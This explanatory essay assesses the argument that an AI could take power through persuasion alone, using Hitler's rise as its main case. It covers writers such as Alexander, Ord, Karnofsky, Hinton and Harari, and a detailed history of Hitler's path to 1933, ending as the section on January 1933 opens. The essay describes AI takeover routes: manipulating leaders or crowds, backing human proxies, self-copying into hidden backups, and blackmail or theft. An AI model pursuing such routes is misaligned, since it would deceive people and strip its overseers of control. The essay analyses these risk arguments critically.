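# Dictators who rose from obscurity as an argument that AI could gain power by persuasion alone

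## What is the argument, and which objection does it answer?

In the debate over risks from artificial intelligence (AI), the argument from dictators is that an AI system with no body, army or legal standing could still come to rule humans by talking to them, because some human rulers began with little more than a talent for talking. Adolf Hitler is the usual example. The blogger Scott Alexander used the argument in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), and the philosopher Toby Ord used it in *The Precipice*, in a passage that Nautilus reprinted as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). Critics reply that Hitler and rulers like him also needed an economic crisis, powerful sponsors, armed followers and existing institutions.

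The argument stems from a worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such a system might give false information, hide what it does or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. The outcome people fear most is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people can no longer take it back. One proposed route to takeover is persuasion alone, which means gaining power only through words that lead other people to act, with no force, office or machinery of one's own at the start. A persuader may still come to command force later, as Hitler did.

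### The objection about bodies

The objection is that an AI is a program running on computers in a building, and people can lock the building or cut the power. Alexander has an imaginary sceptic say that even a mind far cleverer than Einstein is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". The sceptic argues that if an enemy government used the program to invent weapons, the problem would be the government, and asks why the program itself should have any chance of ruling anyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, claims in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that millions of very capable AIs would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world, but he calls their lack of bodies the "best possible counterargument".

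The appeal to dictators is one of several replies, and the others do not depend on history. An AI could use machines. Amodei mentions self-driving cars and other robots already in service, and new robots that AIs might help to build. *The AI industrial explosion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that people already operate factories, direct air traffic and even perform surgery remotely, so a mind with the right equipment would not have to be physically present either. An AI could also use money. People often act for someone they have never met, and Amodei notes that AIs could manipulate large numbers of humans or simply pay them.

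Both replies leave the first step unexplained, since somebody has to connect the AI to the robots and the money has to come from somewhere. Talking requires only a channel through which the AI can exchange words with people. In *Domination*, the writer Matthew Butterick describes HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the most believable AI in fiction. Butterick points out that HAL controls the ship's systems but cannot move about, and depends on persuading the astronauts for everything else, so its credibility with them is critical. Ord goes further and calls it a misconception that an AI would need robots at all, so long as it can entice or coerce people into doing the physical work.

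### An argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, answers the same objection without relying on an exceptional speaker. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) he assumes AIs that are no smarter than people, each able to do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He worries about how many there would be. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.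 The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

Researchers can now estimate the size of such AI populations from chip shipments. In *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Jason Li used the supply of memory chips to estimate that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. These figures are only loosely comparable with Karnofsky's, because Li counts the whole industry's chips while Karnofsky counts one developer's, and Karnofsky assumes that each copy matches a human worker. Epoch AI had earlier estimated about 7 million digital workers in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, but cautioned that humans and AIs have different skills and that one digital worker does not simply replace one human.

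Karnofsky's argument also involves persuasion, but only ordinary competence at it. He expects AIs to recruit human allies through manipulation, threats and sincere promises, and to have those allies rent property and servers that the authorities would take for normal human business. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. None of them has to be a great orator. His argument could therefore hold even if the argument from dictators fails, and it provides little evidence about whether a single persuasive AI could win power.

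### Four premises and a conclusion

Writers who appeal to dictators tend to do it in a few sentences. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Some rulers began with no army, office or fortune.
2. Persuasion was the main cause of their rise.
3. An AI could persuade at least as well as they did.
4. An AI could obtain whatever else the rise required.

Therefore an AI that began with nothing except words could also rise to power.

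The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts all the premises must accept the conclusion. If a ruler began with no army, office or fortune, his rise still had causes that were together enough to bring it about. Those causes were his persuasion and everything else that contributed. If an AI could match the persuasion (premise 3) and obtain the rest (premise 4), it could assemble everything that was enough for him to gain power.

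This works only on a strict reading of premise 4. The AI has to be able to have the persuasion and the rest together, since eloquence in one country and a crisis in another would not give it power. "Whatever else" also has to include the fact that the ruler was human, so people could salute him, vote for him and appoint him. An AI would have to manage without that or find a proxy, a human who seeks or holds power on its behalf, knowingly or not. If the AI obtained the rest by breaking into banks or trading shares, it would have gained power without a body, which answers the sceptic, but not by persuasion alone.

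That derivation did not use premise 2, the claim that persuasion was the main cause, but premise 2 makes premise 4 easier to accept. If speeches explain nearly all of Hitler's rise, then "whatever else" is a short list and few people would dispute it. If they explain only a modest part, the list grows to include an economic slump, well-placed sponsors and a private army, and the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that an AI could obtain these things. So a historian who shows that persuasion mattered less than people suppose does not refute the conclusion, but does show how much more the defender of the argument must prove about AI, and a dictator's biography is a poor source of that proof.

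Some items on the list may themselves be products of persuasion, since a good speaker can persuade a rich man to give money or a crowd to march. The Great Depression, however, was not caused by persuasion.

Two sceptics about AI takeover raise objections that bear on this argument, though neither discusses Hitler. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and much less from brilliant scheming. He says Donald Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from the US government, which hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, objects that chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI trying to take over would start with a "massive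 material disadvantage" against governments and large companies. He adds that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them ended up with significant political power.

Lee's scientists are weak evidence, because none of them was trying to win a political following. His point about material disadvantage is better, but the example of the dictators is meant to answer it, since Hitler too began with almost nothing. Patel's objection, that an orator can earn a crowd's trust and still hold none of a state's authority, seems to me harder to answer. Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power, but he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal capitalist way, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to an AI demagogue.

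### Existence proofs, lower bounds and probabilities

An existence proof is a single real case showing that something is possible, but not how likely it is. A lottery winner proves that people can win, but to judge whether buying a ticket is sensible, one would have to know how many tickets the lottery sold. Similarly, one true case of a ruler who won power by words is enough to answer a sceptic who thinks it impossible. It helps little in deciding how much to worry, because it leaves out the agitators who spoke well and never gained power.

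A lower bound is a stronger idea, that a more capable mind should reach at least the level someone has already reached. Alexander describes Hitler as a lower bound on the harm that superintelligent persuaders could do. This is reasonable as a claim about skill, since a mind that is better at persuasion than any human is at least as good as Hitler was. But it may not hold for results, because Hitler's conquests also depended on his circumstances, and a better speaker in a calmer decade might have achieved less. Ord also speaks of a lower bound, but he applies it to an imagined sequence of steps in which an AI copies itself across the internet, takes over insecure computers, steals money and uses blackmail or propaganda to get human help. He reasons that a pathway humans can understand sets a minimum for what a cleverer system might find.

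The probability that an AI gains power through persuasion also depends on how hard it is to get the other things it would need. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that there is a 90% chance of some AI matching the best human persuaders. If such an AI would have a 90% chance of obtaining everything else, the chance of both is 81%. If it would have only a 5% chance, the chance of both is 4.5%. The historical examples of dictators are consistent with both estimates.

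The number of attempts also matters. An AI running as millions of copies, like the populations Karnofsky describes, might support many candidates in many countries. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a hundred of them would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. But the attempts would probably not be independent. One exposed attempt might lead people to shut down all the copies, and a world without a crisis would hurt every candidate's chances.

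### What "gaining power" can mean

People use "gaining power" to mean winning followers, winning office, or holding control that nobody can reverse. A speaker may achieve one without coming close to the others.

A leader with followers has what philosophers call power-over, the ability to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this need not disempower anybody. For example, a basketball coach decides who trains and who plays where, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Followers can do damage, though, even if their leader never governs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption by AI without any AI gaining control. An AI that stirred up enough people to paralyse a government, without ruling in its place, would be an example.

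A politician who takes office gains authority over taxes, and over police and soldiers who have never heard him speak and may not like him. Followers help him get there, but someone still has to count the votes or sign the appointment. A human proxy would be most useful to an AI for obtaining office.

"Takeover" means control that nobody can reverse. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting those is speculative. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly weaker standard in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where loss-of-control scenarios are those in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of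 Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" to classify such incidents.

That gap matters for the comparison with dictators because history has no example of a ruler whose control nobody could ever take back. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule after twelve years, with enormous loss of life, and Stalin and Genghis Khan, the other two rulers Ord names, died. If an AI could hold that kind of power, it would be because of ways it differs from a dictator. Ord, for example, imagines it having thousands of hidden backup copies, ready to resume the work if people delete the original. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion as one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, which also include evading oversight and self-copying.

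## Who has made the argument, and how do their versions differ?

Writers cite Hitler and other rulers to support at least four different claims about AI. The most modest is that an AI limited to producing words could still get people to use force for it. Some writers treat Hitler as a lower bound for what an AI persuader could do, while others expect AI persuasion to go well beyond anything a human has managed. Still others expect an AI to win power through a human proxy and never rule directly. These claims need different evidence, so a fact about Hitler that refutes one may not affect another.

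### Hitler as a lower bound

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* leads up to the example of Hitler with an analogy about lions. Humans are weaker than lions but keep them in zoos, and Alexander worries that a superintelligence, meaning a mind much more intelligent than any human, would have the same kind of advantage over people. His imaginary sceptic replies that a single human among lions, with nothing to build with, would be killed, and asks what harm a single superintelligence could do. Alexander answers that it would have the whole of human civilisation around it to manipulate, either socially or technologically. This differs from the sceptic's example because a human cannot persuade lions to get him a weapon.

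Hitler is his example of social manipulation. People tend to imagine AIs as brilliant at technology and clueless with people, and Alexander sees no reason to expect this. Persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, but it is still a skill, and a mind far enough beyond ours might equal or exceed the "charming sociopaths" who win followers without normal human emotions. Hitler, he says, used his oratory and his understanding of people's "darkest prejudices" to take over a continent. He asks why superintelligences should do worse than humans who are far less skilled. (He also imagines a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it, which he admits sounds silly, and which would not be persuasion in any ordinary sense.)

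The question works only if Hitler took over a continent through his skill at persuasion. His oratory won him followers in Germany and played some part in his coming to command the German army, but that army conquered Poland and France by force.

Alexander uses the term "lower-bound" a little later, in an aside about Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of the digital currency Bitcoin. Nakamoto posted the design to a cryptography forum, kept a store of the currency and, in Alexander's telling, became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it. Alexander says that if Hitler is a lower bound for superintelligent persuaders, Nakamoto should be one for superintelligent programmers with internet access. He doesn't separately defend the claim about Hitler. In one respect Nakamoto is the better example, because he made a fortune without showing his face or giving his real name, which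 is much closer to an AI's situation than speaking to crowds in person, as Hitler did. However, a fortune gives someone far less power than control of a government.

Alexander also considers the case where careful researchers cut the AI off from the internet and let only trained experts talk to it. He thinks the AI might then be safe but would certainly be useless, because people build such systems to get things from them. If the isolated AI designed a cure for cancer, its keepers would manufacture the chemical and inject it into millions of people. The AI would then have enormous influence without making a speech, because people wanted what it offered, and Hitler's career is little help in understanding that kind of influence.

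### Levels above the human best

Alexander made a bolder claim in an exchange with the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that anything could be so much better at creating cults than the best human cult leaders that it could win over people who normally want nothing to do with cults.

Alexander first answers that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the best manipulator on record is the best possible one. He accepts that this could be true, but he has seen no evidence for it and assumes it is false. By analogy, Socrates might have supposed that nothing could be colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, since Athens rarely gets colder. Scientists later found the real limit, absolute zero, through careful experiment and theory.

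This is a fair reply to anyone who is confident that nothing could be more persuasive than Hubbard, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much more persuasive something could be. Cold does have a limit, but Socrates couldn't have known whether it was ten degrees below an Athenian winter or several hundred. Experiments could help show whether persuasion has a limit and where it is.

Alexander's second answer is that Hubbard was never the upper limit, because people who go further than Hubbard did are no longer called cult leaders. He puts Hitler on the next level, a man with no wealth or standing who joined a party of fifty-five members and by Alexander's count was dictator of Germany about ten years later. Above Hitler he puts Muhammad, whom he credits with a genius for creating movements and does not accuse of being evil or manipulative. Muhammad was a merchant who began by converting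 his family and friends. His city drove him out, but he won over another and came back with an army, and by his death he ruled Arabia. Alexander says the level to worry about is the one above Muhammad.

This ranking orders people by what they achieved, but Alexander reads it as an order of skill. Hitler and Muhammad both came to command armies and Hubbard did not, which could explain much of why they rank above him. Alexander also credits Muhammad with the conquest of the Middle East and parts of Africa by the time he would have turned 80. Muhammad died at 62, so other men led those campaigns, and most of the people they conquered had never heard him speak. Someone might therefore reach a level above Muhammad by having better generals or weaker neighbours, without being a better speaker.

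Alexander anticipates the objection that circumstances helped Hitler rise. He replies that racism and discontent have existed everywhere and always, while there has been only one Hitler, so the man must have made the difference. The reply would work if discontent were all that Hitler needed from his surroundings. But if a rise like his requires both an unusual speaker and an unusual crisis, such rises will be rare even if gifted speakers are fairly common, because most of them will live in the wrong place or decade. We therefore can't tell from the rarity of such rises whether it is the speakers or the crises that are rare.

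People who share Alexander's view have a more direct reason to expect machines to become more persuasive than any human has been, which doesn't depend on ranking historical figures. An AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders and then add advantages they lacked. It could think as long as it liked between sentences, rehearse a conversation many times against simulated listeners, and never say something stupid in anger. This is a good reason to expect more skill, but it doesn't show how much more power that skill would bring.

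### Words that move armies

Ord's claim is narrower. In the passage that Nautilus reprinted, he grants that an AI without robots could produce only words, pictures and sounds, but argues that these are exactly what it would need to take control. He points out that the most harmful people in history were not the physically strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, he writes, came to rule huge territories by using words to get millions of others to win "the requisite physical contests".

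At the end of that sentence, Ord concedes that force was needed, since it took millions of people to win the physical contests. He is saying that a ruler can direct force without exerting any himself, not that words made force unnecessary.

Ord's point is true of nearly every ruler. A king who inherited his throne also sent armies to war by talking, and his soldiers went because he was king. Ord's sentence covers both a speaker who persuades strangers to join him and a commander who can have soldiers shot for disobeying. Hitler was mainly the first in the 1920s and the second in the 1940s. An AI starting with nothing could not give orders like a commander's until it had used persuasion, money or fear to get enough people to enforce them. This distinction hardly matters in a reply to someone who thinks an AI needs robots, but it makes the sentence much weaker evidence that a nobody can talk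 his way to the top. Ord also does not say that his three rulers began as nobodies.

Nor does Ord rely on persuasion alone. He writes that an AI could "entice or coerce" people. The hacking, theft and blackmail in his imagined sequence bring the AI only to the strength of a well-resourced criminal underworld, and it then has to escalate again. He suggests five ways to do this:

- taking over most of the world's computers, to run millions or billions of copies
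- using stolen computing power to make itself more intelligent
- inventing new weapons or economic technologies
- manipulating the leaders of major powers
- having humans under its control use weapons of mass destruction against everyone else

Only the fourth mainly involves influencing people's decisions, and even there Ord mentions blackmail alongside the promise of future power. He calls the whole case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative".

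Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave a similar reply at a conference in May 2023, just after announcing that he was leaving Google. Sara Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he said AIs that cannot pull levers themselves can get us to pull them. He added that a skilled manipulator could get other people to invade a building in Washington while staying away himself.

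Hinton did not name the building, but he presumably meant the Capitol, which supporters of Donald Trump stormed on 6 January 2021. If so, the example is a poor match for an AI that starts with nothing. Trump was already president and had an audience of many millions, and the crowd did not keep him in power. The example does support Hinton's narrower point that a crowd can break into a building while the man they support is somewhere else.

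Hinton also has hidden manipulation in mind. He expects AIs to learn it from all the novels ever written and everything by Machiavelli, and to become so good at it that "You won't realize what's going on". Hitler, by contrast, gave his speeches in public to people who knew they were listening to a politician, and his opponents could read them in the newspaper. Secretly manipulating one person at a time is a separate skill, so public demagogues are weak evidence about it.

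The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives words a larger role than either of them. In an essay for The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, he writes that people used to fear machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means. He now sees the danger in AI's command of language, which he calls the operating system of civilisation. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a session held at Davos that January, he explained why language matters so much. Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can wield them, he said, but to build an army someone has to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate, which people do through ideology and religion. Harari calls this ability humanity's "superpower" and expects AI to take it from us.

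Harari's example is a whole species, so his argument doesn't depend on a few famous dictators. Humans did come to dominate the other animals, and cooperation through language is a plausible reason. But chimpanzees cannot talk, whereas most of Hitler's rivals in German politics were practised speakers. The advantage language gave humans over animals is therefore a poor guide to how much a better speaker can gain over other speakers. Harari himself questioned at Davos whether words still work. Philosophers, scholars and political leaders try to change the world by saying things, and he suggested that "maybe we've reached the end of that road". If that is right, language is becoming a less effective tool, even for an AI that has mastered it.

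Harari also asked his audience to imagine AIs founding a religion with millions of believers. He does not think this far-fetched, because almost all earlier religions claimed that a non-human intelligence had created them. That is an advantage for an AI, which would not have to pretend to be human to attract believers. Still, human prophets and missionaries spread those religions, so they are a precedent for a non-human author with human spokesmen.

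Another story Harari told at Davos is hardly about persuasion. In the traditional account, Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich, weak and disunited, and took it for themselves. Harari complains that leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but overlook it when they think of having AI fight their wars. The Anglo-Saxons didn't have to persuade anyone to arm them, because Vortigern wanted them armed. An AI that gained power this way would have overcome its lack of a body, but not in the way Hitler's example is meant to show.

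### Proxies, and the telephone exchange

An AI that campaigned openly would have to persuade people to be loyal to a machine. Some people who make the argument avoid this difficulty by supposing that the AI would choose an ambitious human and help that person take over a country. They cite Lenin, Napoleon and Hitler to show that one person can do this, and reason that an AI could help someone do it again. The AI could also back several such people at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

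The main attraction of this idea is that it requires fairly modest persuasion. The AI would have to gain the trust of someone who already wanted power and make that person somewhat better at winning it, but it would not have to move a nation more effectively than Hitler did. The proxy would not need unlimited control. Other people constrained even Stalin, but he could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb. A proxy with that much authority could have people build whatever the AI needed to manage without them.

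In this version, a dictator's life is evidence of what a human proxy could do, while the AI's role is closer to that of a campaign manager. The proxy gives the AI the human candidate it would otherwise lack, but may stop listening to it after winning. The AI must also wait for a suitable crisis or try to cause one.

Persuasion played a smaller part in another precedent, the Bolshevik seizure of power in October 1917. In Petrograd the Bolsheviks used the Military Revolutionary Committee as a command centre and took over telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings, while their newspapers, slogans and agitators presented the seizure as the will of the workers. Rival parties failed to organise a response before it was over. People who apply this to AI argue that a system that controlled communications and logistics could sideline a much larger number of humans who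 could not coordinate, and that propaganda would help it do so.

This probably describes how people seize a capital city better than any account based on oratory, but it is no longer an argument about persuasion alone. Armed men occupied those buildings, and the committee belonged to the Petrograd Soviet, a council whose authority many of the city's soldiers already accepted. The closest equivalent would be an AI that people had already put in charge of the telephone exchange.

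Hernán Cortés, another favourite precedent, raises the same difficulty. He brought down the Aztec Empire with a small expedition by making allies of its discontented subject peoples. Winning those allies took persuasion, but Cortés arrived with soldiers, horses and cannon. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is a recent and bloodless case. The company's board dismissed him in November 2023, but more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and within five days he was back in his post, while most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, but too many people depended on him for the decision to last. That counts somewhat against Patel's view that power comes mainly from authority and trust, or at least against the part about authority. However, Altman had already been running the company for years, so his case does not show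 how an unknown could come to matter to anybody.

### What each version needs

Ord, Hinton and Harari all argue that something is possible. The Bolshevik precedent supports the same kind of claim, though it involves more than words. Alexander gives both the lower bound and the levels above it. The table compares these claims, and the one about proxies, with the argument's four premises: the dictators started from nothing (1), persuasion was the main cause of their rise (2), an AI could persuade at least as well (3), and an AI could obtain whatever else is needed (4).

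| Version | What has to be true | Premises it leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People will use force or do physical work for someone who offers them only words | Mainly 4, because the AI still has to obtain the force |
| Lower bound | Hitler's skill at persuasion explains most of what he achieved | 2 and 3 |
| Levels above the human best | Persuasion can go far beyond the human record, and more of it brings more power | 2 and a stronger form of 3 |
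| Proxies | A human with an AI's help can repeat what Lenin or Hitler did | 1 and 4 |

Premise 1 matters less than the emphasis on obscure agitators suggests. Ord's point would hold as well for a king as for a corporal, and an AI looking for a proxy might do better with a serving minister than with an unknown. The premise matters most when someone is arguing that a proxy or an AI could rise from nothing.

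The versions differ most on premise 2. Evidence that Hitler depended on the slump and on powerful sponsors would seriously weaken both of Alexander's claims, because he infers power from skill in both. It would hardly affect Ord's version, which already included the physical contests. The proxy version would also survive if an AI could find the right country and the right moment for its candidate, but Hitler's biography cannot settle whether an AI could do that.

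People can easily move between these claims without noticing. A defender challenged on the history can fall back on Ord's point that words move people to act, which hardly anyone denies, and soon be talking about a persuader greater than Muhammad. But Ord's point is very little evidence that an AI could talk its way past a government. Alexander's argument for that stronger claim depends on Hitler having risen mainly by talking.

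## By what steps did Hitler go from agitator to dictator?

In September 1919 Adolf Hitler was a thirty-year-old soldier with no money and no following. On 30 January 1933 he became chancellor, the head of the German government, and by August 1934 nobody in Germany could lawfully remove him. His speaking helped him at almost every stage, but other people also gave him army pay, then money and a newspaper, then a light sentence for treason, and finally the chancellorship.

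### An army job, 1919

Hitler discovered that he was good at public speaking while the army was paying him and providing his audience. According to Ian Kershaw's *Hitler, 1889-1936* (1998), Captain Karl Mayr, whose Munich office watched political groups and spread nationalist views among the troops, sent Hitler and twenty-five other instructors to a camp at Lechfeld in August 1919. Many of the soldiers there had come back from prisoner-of-war camps, and their officers thought them politically unreliable. Hitler was the star of the course. One stretcher-bearer wrote that he was "a born popular speaker" who compelled his audience to share his views.

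On 12 September Hitler attended a meeting of the German Workers' Party to report on it. The party was one of some fifty parties and organisations that Mayr's informants were watching. He was about to leave when a guest argued that Bavaria should separate from Germany. Hitler argued against him so fiercely that the man walked out while Hitler was still talking. The party's chairman, Anton Drexler, reportedly said, "Goodness, he's got a gob. We could use him." Within a week Hitler learned by postcard that the party had accepted him as a member.

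In *Mein Kampf* Hitler describes agonising for days over whether to join the party. Mayr later claimed that he had ordered Hitler to join and had given him money, worth about 20 gold marks a week, to help the party grow. Kershaw treats this as neglected evidence but does not insist on it. Either way, the army kept Hitler on its payroll until 31 March 1920, although soldiers did not normally belong to political parties. Hitler could therefore work on propaganda all day, while the party's other leaders had to fit politics around their jobs. He had no office, fortune or command, as the first premise of the argument requires, but he had a salary and an employer who wanted him to succeed.

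### Patrons and a newspaper

The party's membership rose from 190 in January 1920 to 2,000 by the end of that year and 3,300 by August 1921. Kershaw attributes this growth largely to Hitler's public profile. By the end of 1920 Hitler had addressed more than thirty mass meetings, most with audiences of 800 to 2,500, and in February 1921 over 6,000 people came to hear him at the Circus Krone in Munich. During one two-hour speech against the Jews, an audience of 2,000 interrupted him fifty-eight times with ever wilder cheering.

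Hitler's message was not new. Germany had about seventy-three groups with the same mixture of racism and extreme nationalism, at least fifteen of them in Munich, and Kershaw says that other speakers could make the same points with no impact. This is good evidence that Hitler's skill mattered, because his rivals in Munich offered the same message to the same angry public. But Kershaw adds that the great majority of Munich's citizens were not captivated by Hitler.

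Even with full halls, the party's meetings and membership fees did not cover its expenses. Elite sponsors, people who use their office, money or command to help an outsider rise, made up the difference. Captain Ernst Röhm, who had helped to arm the right-wing militias in Bavaria, became Hitler's main link to the army and helped him get badly needed funds. Dietrich Eckart, a poet and publicist more than twenty years older than Hitler, introduced him to wealthy families in Munich and found donors among his own friends.

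The purchase of the party's newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, shows how this worked. In December 1920 Hitler heard that rival bidders were after the paper, and he turned up agitated at Drexler's flat at two in the morning. A few hours later Drexler got Eckart out of bed, and they went to see General Franz von Epp. Epp provided 60,000 marks, two thirds of the cash, from army funds, even though the Nazis wanted to destroy the republic the army served. Eckart's house and property were the security. Another 30,000 marks came from other sources, and Drexler, who earned 35 marks a week, personally took on the paper's debts of 113,000 marks.

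Hitler's speaking did attract some of these sponsors. Kurt Lüdecke, a rich and well-connected adventurer, heard him in August 1922 and later wrote of a "hypnotic spell". Lüdecke promoted Hitler to Erich Ludendorff, the general who had largely run Germany during the last two years of the war. He also gave the party money from foreign bank accounts, which was especially useful when inflation was destroying the mark, and equipped a company of stormtroopers at his own expense. By his own account, though, Lüdecke had gone to the rally already "looking for a leader and a cause". A good speech could persuade a man like that to back Hitler rather than somebody else, but it could not have created his wealth or Röhm's rifles.

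### The putsch and the court, 1923 to 1924

The stormtroopers, or SA, were the party's paramilitary force, an armed and organised political force outside the regular army and police. On 1 May 1923 Hitler tried to use armed men in a show of strength against the left, but the army refused to support him and he had to back down. Kershaw concludes that Hitler was powerless without the army. Hitler could have been imprisoned for up to two years over the incident. He threatened to reveal how the army had been training the paramilitaries, and Franz Gürtner, the Bavarian justice minister, made sure he was not charged.

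By November a dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, and Hitler's followers were pressing him to act. On the evening of 8 November he and his armed men burst into a Munich beer hall where Gustav von Kahr, who governed Bavaria with near-dictatorial powers, was giving a speech. Hitler declared a national revolution. The historian Karl Alexander von Müller, who was in the hall, remembered him turning the mood of a hostile crowd within minutes. Kahr and the commanders of the Bavarian army and state police promised to join him, but changed sides as soon as they left the building. The next day the police opened fire on Hitler's marchers, and the putsch, or attempted coup, collapsed. His speech was perhaps the most effective he had given up to then, but he could not take power with it because he did not control the barracks and police stations.

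Hitler's trial should have taken place before the national court in Leipzig, but the Bavarian government insisted on holding it in Munich because its leaders had spent months discussing a march on Berlin with him. The presiding judge, Georg Neithardt, let Hitler speak for four hours and question witnesses at length. A journalist heard one of the judges exclaim, "What a tremendous chap, this Hitler!" The court gave him five years for high treason, with the prospect of early release, even though he was still on probation for a breach of the peace. It also declined to deport him to Austria, ruling that the law could not apply to someone who "thinks and feels as German as Hitler".

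He was free by Christmas 1924, thirteen months after his arrest. His speeches in court made him famous across Germany, and they clearly impressed the judges. But the presiding judge, Neithardt, had also presided over his earlier trial, and Hitler knew enough about the army's part in the plot to embarrass Bavaria's leaders. He told a friend during the trial that he only had to "come out with a bit more" to cause a scandal. An equally skilled speaker without sympathetic judges or damaging secrets might have spent the rest of the decade in prison or abroad.

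### Votes, 1928 to 1932

After prison, Hitler gave up on seizing power by force and turned to elections. The table shows his party's results in free elections to the Reichstag, the national parliament.

| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |

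Between May 1928 and July 1932 the Nazi party's share of the vote rose more than fourteenfold, a gain of almost 35 percentage points. Hitler was already a practised speaker in 1928, and he blamed much the same enemies for much the same humiliations then as he did in 1932. The biggest change was in the economy. By early 1932 more than a third of wage earners had no work, according to the historian Henry Ashby Turner in *A treinta días del poder* (2026), the Spanish edition of a book first published in English in 1996.

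The comparison is imperfect because Prussia, which had about three fifths of Germany's people, did not allow Hitler to speak in public until September 1928, so most Germans could not have gone to hear him before the May election. The party also had far more members and local branches by 1932. But Bavaria had lifted its ban in March 1927, and the Nazis still got only about 6% there in 1928. The party also lost two million votes between July and November 1932, although Hitler was free to speak everywhere and had never been better known.

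The slump alone may not explain why Germans voted for Hitler. Other parties also opposed the government, but the Communists rose only from 10.6% of the vote in 1928 to 14.3% in July 1932, and the conservative Nationalists fell from 14.2% to 5.9%. The slump seems to have made millions of voters available, and something about the Nazis won most of them. Economists and political scientists have since tried to measure the separate effects of speeches, radio, bank failures and local clubs.

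In the spring of 1932 Hitler also ran for president against Paul von Hindenburg, the field marshal who had held the post since 1925. He got 30.1% in the first round and lost the run-off by nearly six million votes, with 36.8% to Hindenburg's 53%. (Turner's Spanish edition gives 36.1% for the run-off, but 13.4 million votes out of 36.5 million is 36.8%.) This was the only free national election in which Germans could vote for or against Hitler by name.

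### The SA on the streets

By the summer of 1932 the SA had more than 400,000 men, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000. Many SA men had joined because they hated the republic or believed in Hitler, but the SA's hostels and soup kitchens also attracted unemployed men. The SA fought the Communists and Social Democrats, who had their own paramilitaries. On 17 July an SA march through a left-wing district of Altona, near Hamburg, set off a battle in which eighteen people died. The historian Timothy Ryback, whose book *Takeover* was reviewed in Publishers Weekly, writes of an "epidemic of murder sweeping the country" in those months.

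Turner points out that the SA frightened many citizens by helping to create disorder, and that the Nazis then won some of them over by promising to restore order. But in *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*, his Washington Examiner review of Turner's book, David Frum lists fear of Nazi violence among the reasons for the party's losses in November.

The SA also made Hitler harder for the government to defy. General Kurt von Schleicher, the army's chief political fixer, warned that suspending the constitution could start a civil war that the army could not win, because it would have to fight the Nazis and Communists at once. A party with the same votes but no private army would have been easier to keep out of power.

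### The bargain of January 1933

Under the German constitution the president appointed the chancellor and could also let him govern by emergency decree. Since 1930 no chancellor had had a reliable majority in the Reichstag, so each had depended on President Hindenburg's decrees. Hitler therefore needed to win over Hindenburg, who was eighty-five, and the few people Hindenburg listened to.

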